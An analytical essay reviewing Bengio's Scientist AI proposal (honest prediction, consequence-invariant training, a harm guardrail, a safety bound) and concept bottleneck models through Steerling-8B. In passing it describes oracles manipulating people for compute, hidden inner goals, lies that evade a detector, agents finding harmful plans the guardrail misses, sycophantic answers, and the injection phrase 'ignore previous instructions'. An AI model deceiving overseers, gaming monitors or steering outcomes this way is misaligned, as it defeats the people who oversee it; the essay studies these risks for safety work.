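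Now four more people write "Sydney". Their posts may have a common cause, such as the assumption that the largest city must be the capital. If so, people would write "Sydney" whether or not it was true, and the extra posts should barely change the probability. If each post instead tripled the odds again, the probability would climb back to 73%, and a popular mistake would outweigh the official record. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A system trained on contextualised data would learn more about the people who make the claim, but would not necessarily become more likely to accept it.

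The result therefore depends on finding good explanations. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might matter, and Q estimates how probable they are and what follows from them. Suppose Q gives the shared-assumption explanation a probability of 0.9, and gives Sydney a probability of 0.02 if the explanation is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. The combined probability of Sydney is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 7%. There are too many possible explanations to check them all, so the system samples a few sets of statements and averages the results.

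The Explainer can also help with harder questions, much as a proof sketch can make someone more confident in a mathematical conjecture than a first impression would. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the Explainer can propose misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that Q evaluates them neutrally.

### An unusual sense of "honest"

Bengio and colleagues judge honesty by comparing Q's answers with Pₙ instead of with Q's beliefs. Pₙ follows from the prior and the data and need not exist inside the network. They call a predictor honest if it is calibrated, meaning its probabilities are neither too confident nor too cautious for the evidence, and non-strategic, meaning its answers do not depend on the effects those answers would have.

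An honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong. If the data contained only author A's post, the honest answer would be that Sydney is probably the capital, so the mistaken model could count as honest. This definition excludes the pressured model, because the teacher's hope of being right is not evidence about which city is Australia's capital.

This definition specifies what an honest answer would be without requiring anyone to find the network's beliefs. But nobody can calculate Pₙ for most interesting questions, so it is hard to check whether an answer is honest. The definition also allows the network to reach conclusions that never appear in Q's answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that the hidden layers might contain such conclusions, and that this would not violate their standard of caution.

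That standard concerns confident errors. For a margin of 0.1, a predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. However, the proof assumes that Q converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Whether a real network would converge is an empirical question.

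### Training that ignores consequences

Earlier researchers proposed "oracle" AIs that would only answer questions. Bengio objects that training an oracle by reinforcement learning to make good predictions gives it an incentive to change the world. The oracle could earn more reward over time by misleading people into giving it more computing power, or by making the world easier to predict. His extreme example is an oracle that gets people to kill one another, since a world without people would be easier to predict.

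Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. Developers train Q on a fixed dataset and score it only on how well it approximates the posterior. No reward, penalty or choice between saved versions of the model may depend on the real or predicted effects of releasing its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes. It also rules out choosing the version whose forecasts were most accurate in deployment, because forecasts can become accurate by influencing events.

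Q can still learn about consequences as facts. If one of its forecasts causes a bank run, developers can record the event and include it in the data for a later predictor. Q can also estimate in advance whether a forecast would cause a bank run, so long as training does not favour versions of Q that cause fewer bank runs. Companies would find this rule difficult to follow strictly, because they normally drop models that their customers dislike.

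Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. They consider every way σ of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If J(Q) is the loss, the objective is consequence-invariant if

J(σQ) = J(Q)

for all such relabellings, and each training update must treat Q and σQ alike too. Training then has no way to prefer one future over another that was equally probable beforehand.

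In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. The predictor announces the probability that the next step will be to the right, and any probability it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true one. Accuracy alone therefore cannot determine which probability in this range it should announce. A predictor with the goal of bringing the point to position 5 could exploit this freedom by announcing 3/4 whenever the point was to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right.

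Swapping left and right gives a mirror image of this world that was equally probable at the start. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two alike, so if it outputs a probability of 3/4 for a step to the right at position 3, it must output 1/4 at position −3. The goal-directed predictor outputs 3/4 at both positions, so it breaks the rule. But a predictor could steer the point towards 0 without breaking the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image.

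The available symmetries therefore limit how much protection this gives. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many useful symmetries exist among real questions, such as those about elections or medicine. They also say that the formal property is difficult to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the plain rule against rewarding consequences still needs study.

### The guardrail

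An honest answer can be harmful, for example if someone asks how to build a bomb. Ordinary computer code around the predictor, called the scaffold, therefore asks Q a further question before releasing an answer: how much would the release raise the probability of some specified harm H? It measures the increase in log-odds:

increase = logit Q(H if released) − logit Q(H if withheld), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

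If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system abstains from giving a prediction. As an invented example, suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds the prediction and 0.3% if it releases it. The increase is about 1.1, so a system with α = 0.5 would abstain.

People choose the threshold and the harm, which they can describe in ordinary language. If the description is ambiguous, Q should spread its probability over the possible readings, so a dangerous reading makes the system more likely to abstain. The guardrail is designed to respond to consequences, but its criterion is written in code that people can inspect.

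The most convincing advantage of Scientist AI's design is that training would not reward it for getting past its guardrail. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, by contrast, models received more reward for lies that the detector missed. However, Scientist AI uses the same network to produce an answer and to estimate its danger, so one error in what the network has learned could affect both.

The guardrail also depends on silence being safe. A system that withholds a medical warning may do more harm than one that gives it, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis. Small risks can accumulate across answers. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09, just under a threshold of 0.1. If the increases added up, 100 answers would multiply the odds by e⁹, or about 8,100. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the guardrail would keep the total risk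 acceptable if Q matched the posterior exactly.

### The safety bound

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. At every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

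R_shell and C_bad are defined by grouping possible predictors into bands by their loss, so that the predictors in one band are about equally far from the posterior. Among the predictors that random initial weights could produce, some share in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within any band.

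All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per billion | Increase in training | Dangerous after training, per billion | Share of trained predictors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 10 times | 10 | 10% |
| Medium | 4 | 5 times | 20 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 50 times | 100 | 60% |

R_shell is 4 per billion and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 200 per billion, or one in five million. The actual probability, the average of the fourth column weighted by the fifth, is 67 per billion. The bound is higher because it combines the worst share with the worst increase, even though they occur in different bands.

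The proof is this arithmetic in general form, and it doesn't establish that either term is small. If C_bad were 250 million instead of 50, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing. The safety case therefore depends on the reasons for expecting both terms to be small.

For R_shell, the reason is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The paper's example is Q as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. Q would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

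The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. A network that had failed to learn that flattery can make a person dependent might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred had this blind spot, the dangerous share could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lay in directions where networks can vary widely without a change in loss, but they have not measured whether this happens.

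A different difficulty with C_bad is that the initial rarity of dangerous networks does not by itself stop training from finding them. Random networks that predict the world accurately are also extremely rare, but training routinely produces them because the loss guides it towards them. The comparison within loss bands is meant to address this. Among equally accurate predictors, a consequence-invariant loss does not directly favour the dangerous ones, so training could favour them only by accident.

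Such an accident could happen if, for instance, dangerous predictors happened to be easier for the training algorithm to reach. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether information available during training, such as gradients, can distinguish dangerous predictors from harmless ones with the same loss. If it can, C_bad may be large.

Researchers could also search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the search could not confirm the claim even if it found none. According to the paper, neither term can be computed directly in practice. Low-loss bands are especially hard to study because random weights almost never produce such accurate predictors, so simple sampling would find none to count.

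The bound also measures danger by the posterior's estimates rather than by what would actually happen. If the data contained no hint that a new compound was toxic, the ideal predictor might release instructions for making it and would still count as safe under the theorem.

A simpler result in the paper's appendix does not need C_bad. If Q keeps approaching the posterior, the risk of using Q approaches the risk of using the posterior. But real training stops before Q reaches the posterior, and the main theorem is meant to cover that case.

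### Hidden goals and self-fulfilling forecasts

Some safety researchers worry that a network trained only to predict might still develop an inner optimiser, a part that pursues a goal nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that the optimiser's origin would not matter. To cause serious harm, it would have to make Q's answers deviate from the posterior in a coordinated way, and the theorem's count includes predictors that deviate this way, whatever produced them. Q also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

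This reply works only if C_bad and R_shell are small. Errors would also be least independent if there were an inner optimiser, since one goal could produce all of them. The argument has some force, because training would not obviously favour a goal that improves predictions no more than honest reasoning does. But only experiments could show how often goals arise by accident.

Forecasts that change the events they describe are another problem. Suppose many voters trust the system and back whichever candidate it predicts will win. A candidate would then have a 90% chance of winning if the system forecasts 90%, and a 10% chance if it forecasts 10%. Both forecasts are accurate, so the system cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, and choosing either one influences the election.

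The proposed solution is to ask Q what would happen if the system announced a particular number, for several different numbers. An announcement q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

where "do" means that the system makes the announcement, as opposed to someone merely learning what it was. If several announcements are consistent, the scaffold chooses between them by a rule that people can audit, such as the lowest probability of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the one that commits least about the future. If none is consistent, the scaffold can use the one that comes closest.

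This keeps the choice out of the network, but someone still has to make it by writing the rule. That person would have some influence over the election, though other people could read the rule and object. The solution also depends on Q answering these hypothetical questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

### Whether "X is true" keeps its meaning

The design depends on Q learning the difference between "people say X" and "X is true", then applying it to subjects such as psychology and politics, where almost all the data are communication acts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system needs some verified statements to work. Their main purpose is to teach it to describe the world itself rather than what people say about it. The hope is that a distinction learned from theorems and program outputs will carry over to human motives.

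Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, could imagine this working well or failing completely. Bengio answered that a failure would show up as uncertainty. If Q had too little information about a subject, its probabilities would stay far from 0 and 1, which is how a cautious system should behave.

It would be more worrying if Q confidently learned the wrong meaning. "X is true" might come to mean "well-informed people would say X", as it does for the reporter in the diamond example that predicts people's conclusions. Q would then confidently repeat those people's mistakes.

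Bengio and colleagues reply that a factual statement has to fit with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, so a wrong meaning would make the data harder to explain. This is a good argument against arbitrary misreadings, but it is weaker here because what well-informed people would say also fits with paraphrases and translations. The two meanings give different answers mainly where measurements overturned an expert consensus. For example, doctors long wrote that stress caused most stomach ulcers, until research in the 1980s pointed to a bacterium. Such records could teach Q the right meaning, but the paper doesn't estimate how many Q would need.

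The paper describes these claims about meaning as premises to test. Researchers could put the same claim to Q in both forms and check whether the answers differ when they should. They could also test Q on kinds of statements that appeared in training mostly as communication acts. The paper offers no guarantee that Q would converge on moral truth, since "Agent A said torture is wrong" is only a fact about agent A.

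Even if Q learned the right meaning, it could answer only questions that someone can put into words. Bengio and colleagues admit that they have only partly solved eliciting latent knowledge, because the network could contain information that no sentence expresses and the Explainer never reveals. They argue that such information could cause serious harm only by showing up in the explanations or by producing coordinated errors, so their argument again depends on C_bad and R_shell. The theorem doesn't help someone who wants to know what information the network contains, because they would still need a way to read the activations.

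Bengio also agreed with Wiblin that current language models probably represent what is true and then distort it in their answers. If so, the main contribution of Scientist AI would be a reliable way to get that information, at least where words can express it.

### Cost, timing and agents

Wiblin questioned whether the plan was practical, because a company that used Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable model would have to train both, which would take roughly twice the computing power. Bengio accepted this as a rough estimate but thought that a guardrail could be smaller, because it specialises in predicting harm. A general agent, by contrast, would need about as much computing power as the leading models.

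He also said the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, and a full-scale system would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy at the time. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments have since committed 300 million Canadian dollars to pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure. By Bengio's estimate, that is enough for a proof of concept but not a full-scale model.

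LawZero could build a cheaper version by fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data with the new objective, but this version would lose the guarantee because the existing model would already have learned to imitate people. Bengio thinks the result would probably still be useful, but this would have to be tested experimentally because the theorem doesn't cover it.

Wiblin explained why many safety researchers work on current models. They reason that if patching those models could cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would achieve four times as much as a perfect method that removed the remaining 10%. He also doubted that companies moving so fast would stop to consider a different approach. Bengio replied that the two kinds of work are compatible, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable to him. He plans to release an imperfect guardrail early and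 pursue stronger guarantees later.

Wiblin offered an argument for the imperfect version. He said Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, which makes little sense if the company does not trust the model. A weaker monitor with different training might be more likely to flag a problem. This is a reasonable case for the guardrail, and it does not depend on the theorem.

But companies mostly want agents that can carry out tasks, and a predictor is easy to turn into one. A program could use Q to estimate how likely each of many actions is to achieve a goal, then take the one most likely to succeed. Bengio intends to build agents roughly this way, with a guardrail that checks each action for harm.

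An agent that searches through many actions can find harmful ones that the guardrail misses. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. An agent that considers 10,000 harmful plans would find about ten that pass, and it might choose one because it achieves the goal so well. The guardrail's average accuracy would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on the plans the agent selects, just as a lie detector's average accuracy was a poor guide to its accuracy on the lies that remained after training.

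Bengio recognises the problem and thinks a fully adversarial contest between agent and guardrail is hopeless. He proposes putting both in one network, having the network estimate how reliable its own answers are, and limiting how far training optimises the agent where the guardrail is uncertain. He says the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for such an agent. But the safety argument in the paper on the predictor excludes agents built on top of it, and the paper's proofs do not cover interacting predictors.

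LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, also excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes, but claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor's training, where both depend on matching the posterior. It is less clear for the finished system, because a stricter guardrail would withhold useful answers more often.

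### What has yet to be built

The largest missing piece is an algorithm for contextualisation. Bengio and colleagues specify only what it must achieve. Many texts will be hard to classify. For example, a table of results in a journal article could count as measurements or as the researchers' claim to have made them, and the difference matters if they invented the numbers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would classify whole sources, such as a database, without checking every statement, and that a small share of errors should make little difference.

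Contextualisation might also protect the system from some attacks. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system would record that someone wrote them, not treat them as an order. But an attacker who could fool the contextualisation step might get a false claim recorded as a fact, and the paper does not claim that the design prevents this.

The training objective also needs work. The paper requires a loss that is lowest when Q equals the posterior, and outlines one that would keep predictions about the future from influencing Q's explanations of the past. It does not yet show that this outline satisfies its formal definition of consequence invariance, and it defers the question of how far a network with limited computing power would fall short of the posterior.

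In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no prototypes or tests of Scientist AI. The page's only experimental paper studies ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights, which could often identify the sentence researchers had targeted when disturbing the models' activations. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November, also describes Scientist AI as still under construction.

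Bengio has described two experiments that could provide the first direct evidence. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune an existing model and measure whether deception falls as training continues. Both experiments would also have to show that the models remain capable, which has already proved difficult. Bengio's team found that the benchmark scores of most open-weight models drop after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that the developers had fitted these models too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a lower score after Scientist AI training would not show that the method had made the model less capable.

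## Concept bottlenecks: routing predictions through named concepts

Scientist AI would change what a network learns from and what training rewards, but the network itself would be as hard to read as any other. A concept bottleneck changes the network itself so that every prediction passes through a set of concepts that people understand. Developers choose the concepts and give each one its own variable. A person can then see which concepts led to an output, and change a concept's value to see whether the output changes.

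### Arthritis and birds

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They built one model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays using ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They built another that identifies birds from 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

Each model has two parts. One part, g, turns the image x into estimated concept values g(x). The other part, f, receives only those values and produces the prediction f(g(x)). Every training image comes with the correct concept values c and the correct answer y, so there are two losses, and training can reduce their weighted sum:

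L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

L_Y penalises wrong answers and L_C penalises wrong concepts. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not represent the named concepts. Developers can also train the two parts separately, with f learning from the correct concept values rather than g's estimates. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), this keeps the concepts closest to their human meanings, but in use f must then handle errors in g's estimates that it was not trained on.

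If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can correct the bone spur value and f will recalculate the grade. Simulated corrections like this made the models considerably more accurate. Because a correction changes only the model's estimate, it shows what the model would predict without a spur, but not what would happen if a surgeon removed one.

On the X-rays, the jointly trained model had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale). On the birds, it got 19.9% wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and about 24% for the separately trained versions. So the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Rudin calls a myth appeared on the birds but not on the X-rays. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on the ordinary bird network, the probes got 9.3% of the attributes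 wrong, about three times as many as the bottleneck models, which shows that the ordinary network had not arranged its information around these concepts by itself.

The bottleneck also has to be complete. If the image can influence the answer by another route, which Koh and colleagues call a side channel, the rest of the network can still respond to the bone spur after the radiologist deletes it from the concepts.

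### What a concept value can carry

Even a complete bottleneck can mislead people, because a variable can carry information that its label does not describe, a problem called concept leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the images included no fours or fives. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so a model that used only the concepts should have been right 50% of the time, but the tested model was right 69% of the time.

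The information leaked because the concept values were degrees of confidence. A nine may look a little more like a four than a zero does, so the two get slightly different values, and the second part of the model can use the difference to guess the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept part without reference to whether digits were odd or even, so training had not rewarded it for passing on this information.

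They also tested several remedies, including adding an unlabelled variable for whatever the named concepts leave out. In an artificial task that depended on three independent concepts, they labelled two and left a spare variable for the third. The spare variable did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes encoded information about the labelled ones.

Another remedy is to make the variables uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other. Suppose one variable is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square. Their correlation is zero, yet the second reveals whether the first is 0. Rounding every value to yes or no is also only a partial remedy, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe much of an image.

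### Concepts in language models

A few dozen concepts may be enough to grade a knee, but they are not enough to determine the next word of a text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen et al., 2024) therefore started with classification. For restaurant and business reviews, ChatGPT generated 248 concepts, such as "overpriced", and a smaller model scored how well each review matched each concept. The network learned to reproduce these scores, and a final layer added them up to decide whether the review was positive. It was right 98.1% of the time, against 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Switching off "overpriced" changed the network's prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews, and according to a separate model, 79% of those reviews did complain about the price.

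One step in the labelling probably causes leakage. ChatGPT suggested separate lists of concepts for positive and negative reviews, and the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever the review belonged to the opposite class. If "overpriced" was on the negative list, a positive review that complained about prices would score zero for it. The variable would then be trained to detect something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", which already contains part of the answer it is supposed to explain. This step also raised the accuracy to the level of an ordinary model.

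Sun and colleagues adapted Llama 3 8B to generate text through a layer of named concepts, with a layer of unlabelled variables beside it. The concepts were broad categories, such as sport and business news, so the unlabelled layer had to carry nearly all the other information needed to write the text. The model could therefore rely on that layer and ignore the concepts. To discourage this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the unlabelled layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions uncertain. When they increased the value of one news category in the concept layer, 85% of the generated texts belonged to that category, compared with 52% without this extra training.

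This is a form of training against a probe, so the unlabelled layer might keep the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. The classifier kept learning alongside the layer, which makes this harder, and the improved control shows that the predictions depended more on the concepts. Training a new, more powerful classifier on the finished layer would better test what information remained there.

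*Concept Layers* (2025) objects that these models are designed for one task at a time, depend on another language model for their concepts, and place the bottleneck only at the last layer. A general-purpose model would at least need a much longer list of concepts.

### Labelling the training text for Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs built such a list for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that it trained with a concept layer from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built the list.

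The researchers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model write 10 to 15 tags for each. For example, a passage about the odds of finding a rare creature in a Pokémon game received tags for video games, random generation and a technical tone. This produced 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped them by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. After adding some shorter lists, they had 33,732 labels. Of these, 33,606 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and eight are "alignment-relevant". A smaller model then learned to apply the labels and annotated about 11 billion passages.

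Many of these annotations are loose. A language model gave the smaller model's labels an average score of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Human raters tended to score about 0.4 points higher than the language model on matched samples from the earlier stages.

A study tested whether the concepts made sense to people. Nine annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with a concept and had to name it. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, the human-written ones 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The labels are therefore reasonable names for patterns in the training text. But the study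 cannot show that the variables inside Steerling follow those patterns, because it tested only the list of concepts.

### Adding up a score

Just before a language model chooses a word, it has a list of numbers, h, that summarises its computation at that position. An ordinary model scores each possible word y by multiplying h by a set of output weights, W_y. The higher a word's score compared with the others, the more probable the word.

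Steerling first divides h into three parts:

h̄ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ says how active the named concept i is, from 0 to 1, and Kᵢ is a list of numbers that training has assigned to that concept. The second sum does the same for unnamed concepts, which the model invents for itself. There are three times as many of these as named ones, or about 101,000. The remainder, ε, is the residual channel. Multiplying each part by W_y gives an exact sum for the word's score:

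score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose Steerling were the pressured model and had to answer the teacher who hopes that Sydney is Australia's capital. With invented numbers, the scores might add up like this:

| Source | Activation | Added to "Sydney" | Added to "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian cities | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| National capitals | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Polite agreement | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
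| Unnamed concepts | – | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Residual | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | – | 5.0 | 4.0 |

"Polite agreement" adds 2.4 to the score of "Sydney" because its activation is 0.8 and its K · W for that word is 3.0. If the two words were the only possible ones, the model would write "Sydney" with a probability of 73%. Setting only "polite agreement" to zero lowers the score of "Sydney" to 2.6 and its probability to 20%. This would give an auditor good evidence that the model gave the wrong answer in order to agree.

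Suppose the list has no concept for agreement and the same variable is labeled "classroom teaching". Its activation is 0.3 in ordinary conversations about school, but rises to 0.8 when the user has said which answer they hope for. At 0.3 it adds 0.9 to "Sydney", which then totals 3.5 and loses to "Canberra". At 0.8 it adds 2.4, and "Sydney" wins. The numbers in the table are the same as before, and so is the effect of switching the concept off. But the auditor would conclude that the subject of teaching makes the model say "Sydney", when the cause is the teacher's hope for that answer, which no label mentions.

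The sum is exact because of how the residual is defined, which limits what its exactness proves. Madsen and colleagues define the residual as ε = h − ΣkᵢKᵢ − Σuⱼ Uⱼ, and substituting this into the formula gives h̄ = h. Removing the concept layer from the finished model would therefore leave its scores unchanged. If the model overestimates a concept, the residual offsets the error, which changes only how the score is divided among the terms. Anyone could write an equally exact sum for any language model and any list of concepts by defining a residual this way. Steerling's sum could be informative only if training gives the variables their meanings and keeps the residual small.

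An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and passed only the named and unnamed concepts to the output. Madsen and colleagues found that leaving out the residual reduced the model's abilities too much, so they kept it. Gao and colleagues found the same compromise in other recent designs.

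### How training limits leakage and the residual

Steerling's main training loss comes from filling in words hidden at random. Three further losses shape the concept layer.

The concept loss compares the named concepts with the annotations. An annotation says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

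If the activations at three words are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to account for what the correct named concepts don't, which should shrink the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Training also drops the residual at random, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so that the model learns to work without it.

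To limit leakage, training sometimes replaced the model's concept estimates with the annotator's labels, as in the separately trained version of the original design. Extra information in a replaced estimate could not lower the main loss. But the replacements became less frequent and stopped by the end of the run, because no labels are available when people use the model. After that, the main loss could reward the model for encoding extra information in its concept estimates.

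The concept loss allows this. If a concept is present and one word in the passage has an activation of 0.99, raising a second word's activation from 0.3 to 0.8 only changes the total from 0.993 to 0.998. The second word's activation can therefore signal something else, like the teacher's hope in the example. The independence loss would not catch this, since it concerns overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Madsen and colleagues argue that checking for correlation is enough here because the scores are simple sums. That is a good answer to the worry about counting the same information twice, but it doesn't establish that a label describes its variable.

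A direct test, like the one with the digits, would be to try to predict the user's stated opinion from the activation of a concept unrelated to opinions. None of the paper's four interpretability measures is such a test.

### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable only if it meets five conditions. They apply these conditions to particular explanations, such as a concept's contribution to a word, and say explicitly that meeting them does not make every part of the network understandable.

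| Condition | What it requires | What supports it in Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables are part of the computation that produces the output | Algebra |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes a variable | Algebra, for changes made in the concept layer |
| Validity | The model has met such changes in training | Training, which tests have to confirm |
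| Interpretation | Each label correctly describes its variable | Measurement |
| Coverage | The variables account for a large enough share of the prediction | Measurement |

The leaking concept meets the first three conditions but fails on interpretation. Nativeness is also weaker than it sounds, because the concepts cancel out of the unedited score whenever the full residual is present. They affect the score independently only when someone changes them and keeps the residual fixed, as in the "polite agreement" example.

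Validity matters most when someone asks which words of a prompt influenced the answer. The natural test is to remove a word and see how the answer changes, but an ordinary model was never trained on prompts with gaps, so the gap itself may affect the answer. Steerling was trained throughout on text with a marker in place of missing words, so it has a learned response to missing information.

Madsen and colleagues use a less direct method. They move gradually from the marker's numbers to the word's numbers and add up the effect of each small step. They describe this as a path of states that the model was trained on, but training included only the two ends, the marker for a missing word and the real word. Replacing the word with the marker in one step would avoid this problem.

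Agreement has a similar limit. The researchers steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's numbers to h in earlier layers, rather than by editing the concept layer, and the algebra does not determine how the later layers will respond. They tested this on 72 concepts late in the main training run, with a language model scoring the results from 0 to 2. Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt that asked for it (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. Further training with a small share of steered examples raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for the text. Most of the gain for the concept probably came from the rest of that training, since similar training without steered examples had already reached 1.21 for the concept and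 0.99 for the text in a shorter trial. Adding the examples in that trial raised these to 1.24 and 1.14.

### The price, and the share that concepts carry

All the evidence here on Steerling's performance comes from Guide Labs, the company that built it. Guide Labs compared models with and without the concept layer, both for ordinary next-word prediction and for the fill-in method. It set four computing budgets for each kind of model, spanning three orders of magnitude. It then trained models of several sizes within each budget and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget.

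The team concludes that the concept layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. One reason to expect this is that the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the network grows, so the layer's share of the weights falls from about 89% in a model with 10 million weights to 4% in Steerling. A prediction based on the small models was also fairly close to Steerling's actual loss (2.61 versus 2.72).

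But the fitted curves do not clearly show a fixed performance penalty. They imply that with unlimited computing power, next-word models with the concept layer would reach a much lower loss than those without it (1.19 against 1.86, with wide margins of error). Madsen and colleagues suggest that the oversized list of concepts raises the loss of the smallest models and makes the curves too steep. If so, those models are a poor guide to the penalty at larger sizes.

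On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%. Six models of similar size from other developers, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Steerling beat two of them, but scored about a tenth below their mean and almost 16 points below the best. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it scored 46.4%, while four of the six scored between 63 and 66%. Since the models also differ in their data and training methods, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the concept layer. The results do show that a model with a concept layer can do useful work, which the earlier text classifiers had not shown.

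Madsen and colleagues also report that models became more interpretable with scale. For example, named concepts matched the annotations better and overlapped less with the unnamed ones. Steerling's overlap score was 1.55, where lower is better. Madsen and colleagues present this as an improvement on the 2.16 they had predicted from computing power alone. However, a second prediction, which accounted for model size and training data separately and fitted the small models better, was 0.62, less than half the actual score.

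Concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling's predictions, measured before the company trained it to follow instructions. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could read. An auditor could find that most of a score came from unnamed concepts.

The formula behind the figure also ignores signs:

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

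If the named concepts add 5 to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 9/10, or 90%. But the total score is only 2, and the residual supplies half of it. A residual that averages 12.4% by this measure could therefore decide which of two words the model picks. For a close choice such as "Sydney" or "Canberra", an auditor would have to check how much each part contributes to the difference between the two words' scores.

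The best evidence for the named concepts alone is a test of which words each concept makes more likely. A language model rated how well those words matched the concept's label, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. This is encouraging because the main training did not directly reward this match. But the test measures how a concept affects the output, not what activates it. "Classroom teaching" could get a perfect score by favouring words such as "pupil" and "lesson" while still responding to the teacher's hopes.

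### What the concepts would show about a lie

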